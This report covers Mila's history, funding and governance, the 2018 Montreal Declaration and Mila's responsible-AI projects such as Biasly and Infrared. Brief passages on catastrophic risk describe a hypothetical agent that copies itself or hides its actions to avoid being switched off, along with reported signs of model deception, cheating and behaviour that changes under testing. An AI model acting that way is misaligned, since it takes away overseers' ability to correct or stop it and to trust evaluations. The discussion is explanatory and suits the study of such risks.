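# Mila, responsible AI and Yoshua Bengio's turn to catastrophic risk

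## What is Mila, and what kinds of AI harm do its researchers study?

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a nonprofit research institute in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Most of its members are university professors and their students. They study machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

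Outside computer science, Mila became known for "responsible AI", its name for research and practice meant to make AI systems fair, accountable, respectful of rights and useful to society. *AI for humanity*, a Mila web page from about 2019, described socially responsible development as "a fundamental component" of the institute's mission. Mila backed the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 set of ethical principles for AI, and hoped to become "the global authority in responsible AI development".

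Starting in 2023, Bengio publicly raised a different concern, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He has since given up the scientific directorship of Mila and started a second nonprofit, LawZero, to work on the problem. Because Mila is more loosely organized than its name suggests, whether this newer work joined its research on fairness and social impact or moved outside the institute depends partly on how Mila runs.

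### From a laboratory to an institute

Mila grew out of a research laboratory that Bengio started in 1993. It took roughly its present form in 2017, when two Montreal universities, the French-language Université de Montréal and the English-language McGill University, began to run it jointly. They worked closely with Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and HEC Montréal, a business school. Mila became a nonprofit in 2018 and opened its current premises in the Montreal neighbourhood of Mile-Ex in 2019. Its members also include professors from Université Laval, Université de Sherbrooke, Concordia University and the École de technologie supérieure.

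Bengio's reputation contributed a lot to this growth. He helped pioneer deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple computing units, each layer working on the output of the one before. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems use this method. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for his work on it. According to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, a short official biography, he decided in 2023 to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks and developing AI for everyone's benefit. He remains a full professor at the Université de Montréal and is now Mila's scientific advisor. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI.

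Mila, which Bengio no longer leads, had 197 faculty members, 1,222 student researchers and 657 research projects under way as of October 2025, according to *Leading in a New Era*, its impact report for 2024–25. Its researchers had published 725 peer-reviewed articles in about a year. The subjects in the report range from wildfire mapping and new refrigerants to autism diagnosis and the detection of faked images, so responsible AI and catastrophic risk are both minority interests at the institute.

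Mila's money comes largely from governments and companies. In 2024–25 it took in C$57.2 million, including government grants, industry contracts and leasing income, and spent C$54.7 million. The federal funding goes back to the 2017 Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, led by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Under the strategy, Ottawa funds three national institutes: Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton. Ottawa also pays for equipment. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists an agreement with Mila, running from 2025–26 to 2028–29, for an AI computing cluster.

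Both levels of government added to this in 2026. Quebec granted Mila $36 million in February for research and talent. The federal government published a new AI strategy in June. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that its measures for the institutes and related organizations included about 70 more research chairs, $130 million to turn AI research into businesses, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a separate federal body created in 2024. By September Mila was negotiating for more federal funding to develop open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, put the sum "in the tens of millions", according to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026).

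Very little of this funding is for studying harm. Governments mostly pay Mila to keep researchers in the country and put their work to use. The one large item with "safety" in its name goes to another organisation.

### Who decides what

Mila's professors work for universities, so its scientific director has much less power than a company's head of research, who, after a change of mind, can close a project and move its people to another.

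AJung Moon, for example, is a core academic member of Mila and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill, where she leads her own laboratory on the ethics and safety of robots and other autonomous systems. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* explains that when she became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment that the federal strategy pays for, the funding was for her own research programme and for training students. Every student at Mila has an affiliated professor as supervisor, according to *Demandes de supervision*, the institute's page for applicants. A doctoral student who arrives to work on fairness therefore answers to a professor, who answers to a university. Mila also lists academic freedom among its values.

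The scientific director leads the institute's research direction and chairs its scientific council. Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's who had run Google's AI laboratory in Montreal, took over the post in September 2025, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. A committee selected by the board of directors and the scientific council chose him. His stated priorities were to keep the quality of research high, help professors and students commercialise their work and support new startups. He said of his influence over researchers, "I'm there to nudge [researchers] in interesting directions."

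Valérie Pisano, the president and chief executive, runs the organisation. Mila's own staff, who work alongside the professors, do much of its social-impact work. They advise companies and cities on responsible AI, run courses and policy programmes, and build applied projects. Mila's managers can redirect these employees but not tenured professors, so a change of priorities at the top should appear first in the staff's work.

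Among Mila's professors, research interests change more through new members joining than through existing members switching subjects. Mila gained 42 faculty members in the year to October 2025, about one in five of the total, which is enough to shift the institute's interests within a few years. When Bengio turned to catastrophic risk in 2023, his colleagues could choose whether to follow him. Fairness researchers at Mila could continue their own work, and nobody could order them to help with his.

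### Harm that researchers can count

Fairness research asks whether an AI system treats groups of people unequally, how to measure the inequality and how to reduce it. Suppose a company uses a model to decide which job applicants get an interview, and 100 men and 100 women apply. The model selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the selection ratio:

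30% ÷ 60% = 0.5

A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. Here a woman's chance of an interview is half a man's, and anyone with the company's records can calculate this without examining how the model works internally.

The ratio is harder to interpret. If 60 men and 60 women met the requirements of the job, the model found every qualified man and missed half of the qualified women, which looks like plain discrimination. But if 60 men and only 30 women met the requirements, and the model selected exactly those people, then every qualified applicant got an interview and the ratio is still 0.5.

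The same remedy also has different effects in the two cases. If the company keeps its 90 interviews and gives 45 to each group, the ratio rises to 1 in both. In the first case, qualified men and qualified women then also have the same chance of an interview, 45 in 60. In the second, the company turns away 15 qualified men and interviews 15 women who did not meet the requirements, so equalising one measure makes another unequal. The requirements may also be the problem, for example if "qualified" just means similar to the people the company hired in the past. Fairness researchers spend much of their time on choices like these, which arithmetic alone cannot settle.

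Shalaleh Rismani, Leah Davis, Negar Rostamzadeh and AJung Moon, researchers at Mila and McGill, examined nearly 800 measures of AI's social and ethical effects. According to Mila's summary, most of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most apply to a model or its outputs. Few trace how a model leads to actual harm through the people and software around it. The selection ratio has the same limit, because it would miss a recruiter who ignores the model whenever it recommends a woman.

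Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, including unequal treatment, harassment, loss of privacy and unsafe advice. Their victims exist, and researchers can, at least in principle, find and count them.

### Harm on a very large scale

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale. It includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing its ability to shape its future. A catastrophe could happen in two main ways, which call for different defences.

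One kind of harm is misuse, where a person wants to do harm and AI makes it easier. The 2026 International AI Safety Report classes cyberattacks as misuse. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, AI systems can write harmful code and find software flaws that criminals can exploit, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. Most such attacks are ordinary crimes, but a catastrophic one could, for example, shut down the hospitals or electricity supply of a whole country. Defences against misuse try to stop the person by refusing the request, restricting access to the model, or repairing the flaw before an attacker finds it.

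The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, an owner might tell an AI agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps, to keep an online service running at all costs, and later decide to switch the agent off. Being switched off would end the service, so an agent that pursued only that goal would have a reason to copy itself to another machine or hide what it was doing. This would be a malfunction if the owner noticed and shut the agent down, but a loss of control if nobody could. Restricting access does not help much here, because the danger comes from the system rather than its user.

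Researchers cannot count victims of catastrophic AI harm as they can count rejected applicants, so they look for warning signs in laboratory tests, and some have appeared. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness among the new abilities of leading models. According to Vietnam Investment Review, some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a good result on a safety test says less about what the model will do in ordinary use. These are signs that parts of the problem exist, but they do not show how likely the full disaster is. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is over how far one can reason from the parts to the whole.

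"AI safety" can mean work on catastrophic risk or, more broadly, the prevention of any serious harm from AI. In 2025 Mila set up a staff team called the AI Safety studio, whose first project dealt with people in psychological distress who misuse chatbots. That is a present harm, so the project counts as safety only in the broad sense. Counting everything at Mila with "safety" in its name could therefore overstate how established catastrophic-risk work is there.

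### Five tests of integration

Better evidence comes from five things that two lines of research can share or keep apart.

| Test | Points to integration | Points to separation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The same people work on both, or supervise students in both | Each has its own people, and those who change subject also change employer |
| Money | One budget pays for both | Funders pay for catastrophic-risk work through another body, or reserve their gifts for it |
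| Premises | Both groups use the same offices and computers | Each has its own |
| Research agendas | A common plan sets questions that need both kinds of expertise | Separate plans, or one plan that leaves a subject out |
| Papers | Joint authors, or experiments that measure both kinds of harm | Different authors, methods and measures |

Shared premises, staff and money are not equally good evidence of a joint programme. Premises are the weakest, since a landlord and a tenant can share a building without sharing any work. Shared staff can mislead when the overlap is a single person. Bengio has posts at both Mila and LawZero, but a fairness researcher who took up loss of control, or a loss-of-control researcher who took up fairness, would be much better evidence. Funding has to be judged by its conditions. Mila reported nearly $2 million in donations in 2024–25 to support Bengio's leadership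 in AI safety, public policy and risk mitigation. The institute's role in securing the money suggests integration, but the donations were for one man's work.

In November 2026, Mila's website listed six research priorities: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics. Catastrophic risk had no heading of its own. It may be covered under responsible AI or not at all, and finding out would require looking at the projects themselves.

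Papers are probably the hardest evidence to produce for show. A guardrail, for example, is a separate system that checks an AI model's outputs or proposed actions and blocks harmful ones. A team could test whether it stops requests for help with a cyberattack, and whether it wrongly blocks harmless requests more often when they are written in one dialect than in another. That experiment would need both kinds of researcher, whereas separate papers on fairness and deception at the same conference would need only a shared affiliation.

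Little contact between fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers could be normal for Mila, where professors choose their own subjects. A robotics group and a language group there might share few papers too. The case that the two groups have separated is stronger if people, money and projects left Mila's structure altogether, or if researchers who had reason to work together chose not to.

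## What did the 2018 Montreal Declaration ask for?

In December 2018, the Université de Montréal published the Montreal Declaration for anyone who builds, uses or regulates AI. It is probably the fullest statement of what "responsible AI" meant to Bengio and his colleagues before he turned to catastrophic risk. His later work looks like a continuation of a Montreal programme if the declaration already covered loss of control, and like a new addition if it didn't.

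### From seven values to ten principles

The work began in early November 2017, at a university forum on the socially responsible development of AI. A group of experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI offered a first draft with seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, the university then took the draft to the public in 15 deliberation workshops over three months, and more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people took part. Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists "citizen cafés" in several public libraries and a workshop at a museum in Quebec City.

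Organisers opened a workshop by explaining what AI is and what ethical questions it raises. Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, then discussed a short story set in 2025 and proposed rules to deal with it. In one story, an elementary school class has an AI assistant, AlterEgo, that detects learning disabilities and recommends ways to teach each child. Participants asked who could see the data and whether a child would have to live with "his profile" throughout school. In another, a couple's smart refrigerator, watches and phones send data about their diet and sleep to their health insurer. In a third, Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, has a care robot that lets her family check everything she says to it, and the group wondered whether she would want that.

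In all three stories, the machine does roughly what its makers intended. The trouble comes from how other people use the data, or from what they stop doing once a machine is there.

Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, later told members of Canada's Parliament why the university had consulted the public and not only experts. He argued that AI affects everyone, that experts alone cannot settle conflicts between values in a diverse society, and that the public will not trust AI without a say in it (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

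The final text has ten principles. It kept five of the experts' original values as headings and dropped justice and knowledge, although a new heading, equity, covers much of what justice had. The other new headings were solidarity, inclusion, environmental sustainability and caution, which is the principle closest to today's arguments about catastrophic risk.

### Who wrote it

The Université de Montréal led the project, with support from CIFAR and Quebec's public research funding agency, the Fonds de recherche du Québec. Dilhac headed the committee that developed the text. He and Christophe Abrassart, a design professor who ran the citizen deliberations, were the project's two scientific co-directors. With the scientific coordinator, Nathalie Voarino, they wrote the long account of the process, *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*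 (2018).

Bengio sat on the steering committee. The credits of Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* list him among 18 people, most of them from philosophy, law, health and other fields outside computer science. The list also includes Joëlle Pineau, who then directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

Mila played a modest part in the Declaration. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credits the university with the text and says that Mila "supports" it and invites citizens to sign. The Declaration is therefore good evidence of the ideas around Mila in 2018 and of what its scientific director was happy to endorse, but weaker evidence of what Mila's professors were working on.

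### What the principles would require

Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets out ten principles, each with four to ten more detailed clauses.

| Principle | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Well-being | AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow |
| Respect for autonomy | AI must increase people's control over their lives and surroundings |
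| Privacy and intimacy | AI and data-collecting systems must not intrude |
| Solidarity | AI must be compatible with bonds among people and generations |
| Democratic participation | People must be able to understand, debate and control AI |
| Equity | AI must contribute to a just and equitable society |
| Diversity and inclusion | AI must not restrict cultural diversity or people's choices of lifestyle |
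| Caution | Developers must try to anticipate harm and take steps to avoid it |
| Responsibility | AI must not reduce human responsibility for decisions |
| Sustainable development | AI must be environmentally sustainable |

The principles have no order of priority, and circumstances can give one more weight than another. Dilhac gave the members of Parliament the example of medical data, where privacy may matter less if using the data improves patients' health and each patient has consented.

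If a company built AlterEgo, the Declaration's equity principle would require that it not "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination". A system trained on past diagnoses would learn to overlook the same kinds of children that schools had overlooked. To check for this, the developer would need to test AlterEgo on children whose difficulties specialists had already confirmed. If it identified 80 out of 100 such children who speak French at home, but only 50 out of 100 who speak another language, the developer would need to narrow the gap. How much is unclear, because the Declaration contains no measure of discrimination and sets no limit on the gap.

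Equity also covers more than the model's outputs, so a system could pass every statistical test of fairness and still fall short. The company would need to ensure acceptable working conditions for the people who prepare its data, and even for those who extract the raw materials for its hardware. The product should also reduce social inequalities, which would be hard to do if the company sold it only to expensive private schools.

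The principle of democratic participation would require the company and the school to explain themselves. A diagnosis affects a child's quality of life, so AlterEgo's creators would have to understand how the system reached it, and someone would have to justify it to the parents in language they understand. That person would have to name the factors that mattered most, perhaps slow reading and confusion between certain letters, as a human specialist would be expected to do. A score of 0.87 from the model would not be enough. The parents would also have a right to know that an AI was involved. The company would have to open its code to the relevant authorities and report errors and data leaks to them and to the families.

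The intelligibility clause sets a demanding standard for deep learning, because the designers of a large network often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Read strictly, the clause would keep many such systems out of schools, courts and hospitals. Bengio supported the text even though it would have restricted the technology he helped create.

### How far the caution principle goes

This principle appears as "caution" in the table of contents and "prudence" on its own page. Everyone involved in developing AI must anticipate the adverse consequences of its use "as far as possible" and take appropriate measures to avoid them. AlterEgo's developer would have to test the product before release, without putting children's well-being or reputation at risk, and let public authorities examine the tests. The developer would also have to consider who else might want a list of children with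 learning difficulties, and protect the data from them.

The declaration clearly covers misuse. One clause calls for ways to limit the harmful uses of "dual use" research, which could serve both good and bad purposes. Under another, it is prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety "and has a high probability of occurrence".

That last condition matters a lot for catastrophic risk. Imagine two AI models for designing molecules. If the developer publishes the first, there is a 90% chance that someone will misuse it and kill 100 people. With the second, the chance of misuse is only 1%, but a million people would die. The expected number of deaths is:

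First model: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Second model: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The clause clearly applies to the first model and not to the second, though the second is over a hundred times worse by this measure. A developer could still withhold the second model under the general duty to avoid adverse consequences, which has no probability threshold. But people who worry about catastrophe often have this sort of unlikely, enormous harm in mind, and the one clause on withholding gives them little help. They would also have to answer a clause under democratic participation that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all".

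The clause on withholding also covers access to an algorithm that already exists, and the clause on testing covers products on their way to the market. Neither addresses when a laboratory should decide not to build something, or how it should handle a dangerous system kept for its own use. Large-scale harm falls within the principle, since "public health or safety" is broad enough to include an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, but the Declaration does not treat catastrophe as a separate problem with its own rules.

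### Machines that people cannot stop

None of the ten principles or their clauses addresses an AI system that escapes human control. The closest clause, under democratic participation, states that "we must at all times be able to verify" that AI systems are doing what their makers programmed them to do. Some models now behave differently when they detect a test, which would make that very difficult. But the clause appears among rules about transparency and public accountability, and no clause covers what to do with a system that nobody can verify.

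Two clauses of the responsibility principle limit what people should hand over to machines. One requires a person to make the final decision in matters that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation, "where time and circumstance permit", and the other allows only humans to decide to kill. Both depend on machines leaving decisions to humans when their owners set them up that way, which would no longer hold if people lost control of the machines.

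Under the same principle, only humans can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI's recommendations. Yet if a system does damage after its makers have proved it reliable, and people have used it as intended, it is "not reasonable" to blame those who developed or used it. That seems fair for a freak accident with a medical device, but it could leave no one to blame when an advanced system passes its tests and then does something nobody expected.

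The recommendations that accompanied the principles had similar priorities. The eight main proposals included independent citizen scrutiny, audits and certification of AI systems, ethics education, and protection against political manipulation, but none was about keeping advanced AI under control.

Plenty of thoughtful people in 2018 knew about the possibility of losing control of AI but thought it was too early to worry about it. The UNESCO Courier (2018) interviewed Dilhac for an issue on AI during the drafting of the declaration. He was worried about racial profiling, programs said to identify criminals by their faces, and one that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs. In the same issue, two UNESCO staff members set aside AI with the full range of human abilities because experts did not agree that it was feasible. The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder told the magazine that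 there was "an exaggerated anxiety" about losing control of machines.

### What Bengio feared in 2018

On 5 December 2018, the day after the launch, Bengio gave his reasons for supporting the Declaration in an essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. He had been concerned "from the get-go" about lethal autonomous weapons, or killer robots. He wrote that machines do not understand the moral context of killing and that such weapons could destabilise the world order.

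Bengio also said that automation might put millions of people out of work, and he reported strong support among computer scientists for some kind of guaranteed income. He explained that a system that learns from people's behaviour picks up their biases, and that using it can make the bias worse. For example, if police send more officers to a neighbourhood because a program has marked it as risky, those officers will report more crimes there, which will make the program seem right. Researchers were developing algorithms that discriminate less, but he thought governments would have to force businesses to use them.

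The essay does not mention loss of control or human extinction. The weapons it discusses could destabilise the world order and cause a catastrophe, but in Bengio's account that would happen because people built and used them. His remedies were political: new laws, a stronger safety net and scientists who take part in public debate. He described his own participation as a duty.

Bengio later treated the Declaration as separate from the subject of AI systems that might turn against people. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions it near the start, as background reading on discrimination and the concentration of power, before discussing catastrophic risks. He did not claim that the Declaration had anticipated those risks.

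### A voluntary text

Compliance with the Declaration is voluntary. Its principles are vague, but so are the professional codes of lawyers and engineers, as the McGill law professor Jennifer Raso pointed out in *Responsible AI* (2024). But a client can complain about a lawyer, and officials can investigate and impose a penalty. Raso argues that responsible AI initiatives make broad commitments without "teeth". A company could sign the Declaration, sell AlterEgo without checking how it treats minority children, and face no consequence except perhaps some damage to its reputation.

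Raso also criticises the drafting, noting that the public record does not show exactly who attended the consultations or how far they could dissent, and that the team had no experts in race, disability or media studies, fields with a long history of criticising technology. Raso links this to the Declaration's treatment of harm as something still to come, when algorithms were already wrongly denying people benefits and misidentifying faces. The stories set in 2025 partly support the point, although the discrimination and loss of privacy that participants discussed were not distant concerns. The later debate about catastrophic risk looked much further ahead than the Declaration did.

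One clause in the text prohibits discrimination based on sexual, ethnic, cultural and religious differences, among others, so Raso is wrong to conclude that hierarchies of race and gender appear acceptable under it. Raso bases this conclusion on the next clause, an equity clause that opposes domination based on "power, wealth, or knowledge".

The sociologists Roberge, Senneville and Morin, whose work Raso draws on, made a more interesting complaint in *How to translate artificial intelligence?* (2020). They objected that the drafters had decided in advance what the problems were, and so avoided asking whether some AI technologies should exist or be legal at all. They had surveillance in mind, but the same omission would trouble anyone who wanted a laboratory to stop building a dangerous model.

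Dilhac did not dispute that the Declaration was non-binding. He told the members of Parliament that its purpose was to guide standards and laws, and that industry should stop trying to write the ethical principles or the legislation. He compared it to the Declaration of Helsinki, the principles for medical research on human beings, which is also non-binding. The comparison is a good one, but Helsinki matters because ethics committees and medical journals expect researchers to follow it. The Montreal Declaration would need institutions that expected AI developers to follow it too.

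Other witnesses spoke fairly well of the Montreal Declaration. Ben Wagner criticized ethics frameworks that have no institutions behind them but explicitly exempted it, according to openparliament.ca. Diane Poitras, who headed Quebec's privacy regulator, called it "a kind of voluntary code" and a step in the right direction. But she thought the time had come for binding rules and outright bans on some systems, according to openparliament.ca.

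### Who took it up

By November 2021, 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed the declaration, according to a presentation by Abitbol (2021). The official list, Université de Montréal's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*, has since reached 306 organisations, including a homework-help charity, Quebec's professional order of physiotherapists and a free-expression network in Southeast Asia. The best-known signatories highlighted in the university's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* are mostly public bodies and universities, such as the City of Montreal, Quebec's financial regulator, McGill and Mila itself. None of the highlighted signatories is a large AI company.

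Signing the Declaration may not change much in an organisation's practice. In autumn 2023 the doctoral student Alexandre Bretel, working at Mila with Dilhac among his supervisors, studied the signatories for his *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023). He contacted nearly 150 organisations and obtained about ten interviews, a response rate of about 7%. One organisation had an ethicist who followed a project from design to market, and it thought that any company without an ethicist should hire one for its projects. Overall, Bretel judged that organisations were still working out the ethical and legal issues that applied to them. Many had signed the Declaration as a general charter of ethics, though they had little to do with computing. The signatories he didn't interview may well have been doing less, since organisations with something to show have more reason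 to agree to an interview.

The university's activity report for 2018–2022 lists outreach and practical projects based on the principles or "inspired by" them, and sets future priorities. The report drew on consultations with the Declaration's authors, partners and signatories, so it is the project's account of itself (Université de Montréal, 2022). Some of the later follow-up it describes was small, such as a $13,276 grant for a project on AI and disability, and a play about responsible AI.

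The Declaration's clearest institutional legacy is at Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI. At the Declaration's launch, Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, predicted that the new observatory would base its work on the principles, and his office went on to promote and use them. In 2025, Obvia chose the ten principles as the basis for its *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, which turns them into open-ended questions for teams that design or manage AI systems.

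Influence on governments is harder to establish. Université de Montréal's *Toolkit* lists the federal government's tool for evaluating algorithms among resources "based on" or "inspired by" the Declaration, but this does not show that federal officials drew on it. The consultation method may have had more appeal than the principles. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, cited the workshops as an example of what was missing from the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill criticized for its limited public consultation.

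That bill would have given Canada a general AI law, the kind of binding rules that Dilhac wanted his principles to guide, but it stalled in Parliament. According to *Canada's new AI for All strategy* (2026), by the law firm BLG, the federal strategy of June 2026 does not revive the bill and instead spreads responsibility for AI across different bodies.

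## What did Mila's responsible-AI programme do before 2025?

Mila gave much of its practical work on responsible AI to a staff team called AI for Humanity. In April 2024, Mila listed the team's activities, which included software projects, two books with United Nations agencies, several training courses and advice for small companies. Mila also said there that it had created the Montreal Declaration with the university, a bigger role than it had claimed in 2018. Mila's professors ran their own research on fairness and ethics, and some also worked on the team's projects.

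### Biasly

Biasly, the project with the fullest public record, aimed to find misogynistic language in text, explain what was wrong with it and suggest better wording. According to Mila's *Biasly*, Andrea Jang, Carolyne Pelletier, Ines Moreno and Yasmeen Hitti devised it at the AI4Good Lab, a summer course in machine learning for women and gender-diverse people, and developed it further as interns at Mila. Mila's staff then took over, and from 2021 about twenty people worked on a set of labelled examples for training a model.

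Most earlier misogyny datasets came from social media, where misogyny is often blatant. In *Biasly*, Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) used film subtitles to study the milder misogyny found in ordinary conversation. Business emails contained too little misogyny to study. They took American films from the previous ten years, excluding westerns, period pieces and documentaries, and split the dialogue into three-sentence passages. They kept 10,000 passages, of which 70% contained "she", "her", "herself", "woman" or "women" and the rest were random.

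Ten annotators labelled the passages for C$25 an hour. All had studied linguistics or gender studies, and only one was a man. Three annotators labelled each passage, with at least one from each discipline. They worked from a definition of misogyny as "hatred of, dislike of, contempt for, or ingrained prejudice against women" and helped write the labelling rules. In a trial round, the annotators described the beliefs they saw in the text without a list of types from the organisers. A workshop turned their notes into 12 categories, such as trivialization, dehumanization and gendered slurs.

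For each passage, an annotator first decided whether someone could perceive it as misogynistic. If so, the annotator chose the categories, rated the severity on a sliding scale that the software recorded as a number from 0 to 1,000, and, where possible, rewrote the passage to reduce the misogyny while keeping the meaning. In one mild example, a character calls a woman "girl" while asking her for a moment alone, and all three annotators deleted the word. In a severe one, a man recalls that he and his friends passed a woman around like a baton, and the annotators could soften the line but not remove the misogyny.

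They often disagreed. The 30,000 labels included 5,600 that marked a passage as misogynistic, spread over 3,159 passages, so a passage with any such labels had on average fewer than two of a possible three:

5,600 ÷ 3,159 ≈ 1.8

The annotators' agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sheppard and colleagues counted a passage as misogynistic if any of its three annotators did, because they did not want a majority to overrule the one person who had noticed something.

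They then trained several language models, all small by today's standards, on 80% of the data and tested them on passages left out of the training data.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a passage is misogynistic | 83% of answers correct |
| Name every category that applies | All categories correct for 35% of passages |
| Predict the severity | Predictions explained about 18% of the variation in annotators' scores |
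| Rewrite the passage | 23% of rewrites identical to an annotator's |

A program that always answered "not misogynistic" would be right about 68% of the time, so 83% accuracy is a moderate improvement. Out of every 100 passages labelled misogynistic, the best model found 72 or 73. In the test run that the team examined closely, it missed 85 passages, of which 69 had been flagged by only one of the three annotators and just one by all three. Its false alarms were more basic mistakes, and included remarks about female animals and about girls who were actually children.

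The misogyny that the model missed was mostly in cases where people disagreed, and better software would not settle those disagreements. A company using such a model to screen its job adverts would have to decide whether an objection from one person in three was enough to flag an advert.

The annotators' rewrites cut the average severity from 345 to 54. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the annotators scored their own work and skipped passages they thought impossible to fix. Sheppard and colleagues also warned that models trained on film dialogue might do worse on social media, and that someone could use the data to make misogyny harder to detect.

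Mila released the dataset in 2024, but its Biasly page still describes the writing tool as in development. Biasly's clearest influence so far is on how other people build datasets. Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025) worked with experts from the social sciences and humanities to make a Swedish equivalent, *BiaSWE*, which Mila counts as inspired by Biasly. *AI4Humanity and Biasly*, a University of Toronto case study by Meager, presents the team's process as a potential model of good practice. Neither is evidence that Biasly has reduced the misogyny people encounter.

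### Infrared

Infrared, a project on human trafficking, changed its purpose partway through. Its research lead was Reihaneh Rabbany, a McGill professor and Mila member who had already worked on InfoShield, an algorithm that searches online escort adverts for suspiciously similar wording. One trafficker often writes the adverts for four to six victims, according to The Next Web's *New algorithm scans through escort ads to find victims of trafficking* (2021). Mila reported that InfoShield flagged trafficking adverts with 85% precision, meaning that experts had also identified 85 of every 100 adverts it flagged. The researchers hoped it would help police direct their investigations.

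Infrared began with a similar aim, to find trafficking rings in online adverts. The team later decided to build it for survivors instead of the police. In its application to a social-innovation competition, published as MIT Solve's *Infrared*, the team explained that a false alarm could send police after sex workers who had not been trafficked. Even a correct alarm could make things worse for a victim who distrusted the police or did not want to leave yet. In regular meetings over six months, survivors advised the team on which signs of trafficking mattered and pressed for a model that would infer trafficking only when several signs appeared together.

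The finished tool is for survivors who have already asked a support organisation for help. A caseworker enters phone numbers, dates and places, the software searches archived adverts for matches, and the survivor confirms which adverts are about them. The software also scores how well the adverts support the survivor's account, so that a court has evidence beyond testimony.

The team also checked the model for bias by removing demographic details and seeing whether its predictions changed. The results were mixed, and the team concluded that it needed new measures of fairness. The work has taken more than six years. According to Mila's *Infrared*, caseworkers at one organisation have tried the platform with made-up data rather than real cases, and Mila is looking for a permanent host.

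AI for Humanity also worked on satellite maps of sustainable farming, speech recognition for Indigenous languages, and software to check companies' statements about modern slavery. Most of these projects were meant to use AI as a remedy. Mila put two different kinds of research under responsible AI, one on the harm that AI itself causes and the other on reducing harms, such as trafficking and slavery, that people do with or without AI.

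### Advice for governments

Koseki, Jameson and colleagues wrote *AI & Cities* (2022), a guide for a partnership between Mila and UN-Habitat, the UN agency for towns and cities. They stressed that a good purpose does not make a system responsible, because even a well-meant system can "replicate or compound social inequalities".

The guide covers five stages in the life of an AI system, from deciding what problem to solve to maintaining the finished product, and gives city officials questions to ask about each risk. The first is whether AI is the right tool at all, a question that sociologists had accused the drafters of the Declaration of avoiding. Another is what a system was originally designed for, which officials should ask before using it for something else. In one of the guide's examples, police used a model developed to detect earthquake aftershocks to predict crime, and it led patrols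 to target poorer areas disproportionately.

Mila's book with UNESCO, *Missing Links in AI Governance*, edited by Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi (2023), has 18 chapters by different authors. Its subjects include independent audits of AI systems, Indigenous rights, the treatment of LGBTI people and the concentration of power in large AI companies, according to AIhub's *Missing links in AI governance* (2023).

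In spring 2023 the federal innovation department commissioned Mila to explore what "psychological harm" from AI might mean. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reported that Bill C-27, which contained the federal AI law that later stalled, would have covered damage to a person's "physical or psychological well-being". Regulators would therefore have needed an agreed way to recognise psychological harm. Mila assembled experts from several fields for a workshop, and Shalaleh Rismani led a review of existing research.

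### Courses

Mila based its training programmes on the belief that AI researchers and professionals learn very little about ethics or law in their formal education. TRAIL (Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning) taught them how to assess a system's likely effects and introduced tools for building it responsibly. As an indication of scale, Mila reports that 162 professionals took the course in 2025 and another 244 people, including judges and public servants, took custom versions.

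The summer school on responsible AI and human rights, which Mila ran with the Université de Montréal, was smaller. In 2025, its third year, it had 41 participants and lasted five days. One participant, who blogs as syntactic (2025), wrote in *Rethinking Responsibility* that they had expected technical methods for reducing bias but were more struck by the human problems that people in other fields were grappling with.

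In 2024, Mila launched Indigenous Pathfinders in AI with Indspire, an Indigenous education charity. Participants built systems themselves rather than only being consulted. The programme had 11 participants in its first year and 21 in its second, when they produced eight prototypes for community priorities such as health, language and food. It later inspired two participants to create a tool that matches Indigenous students with scholarships.

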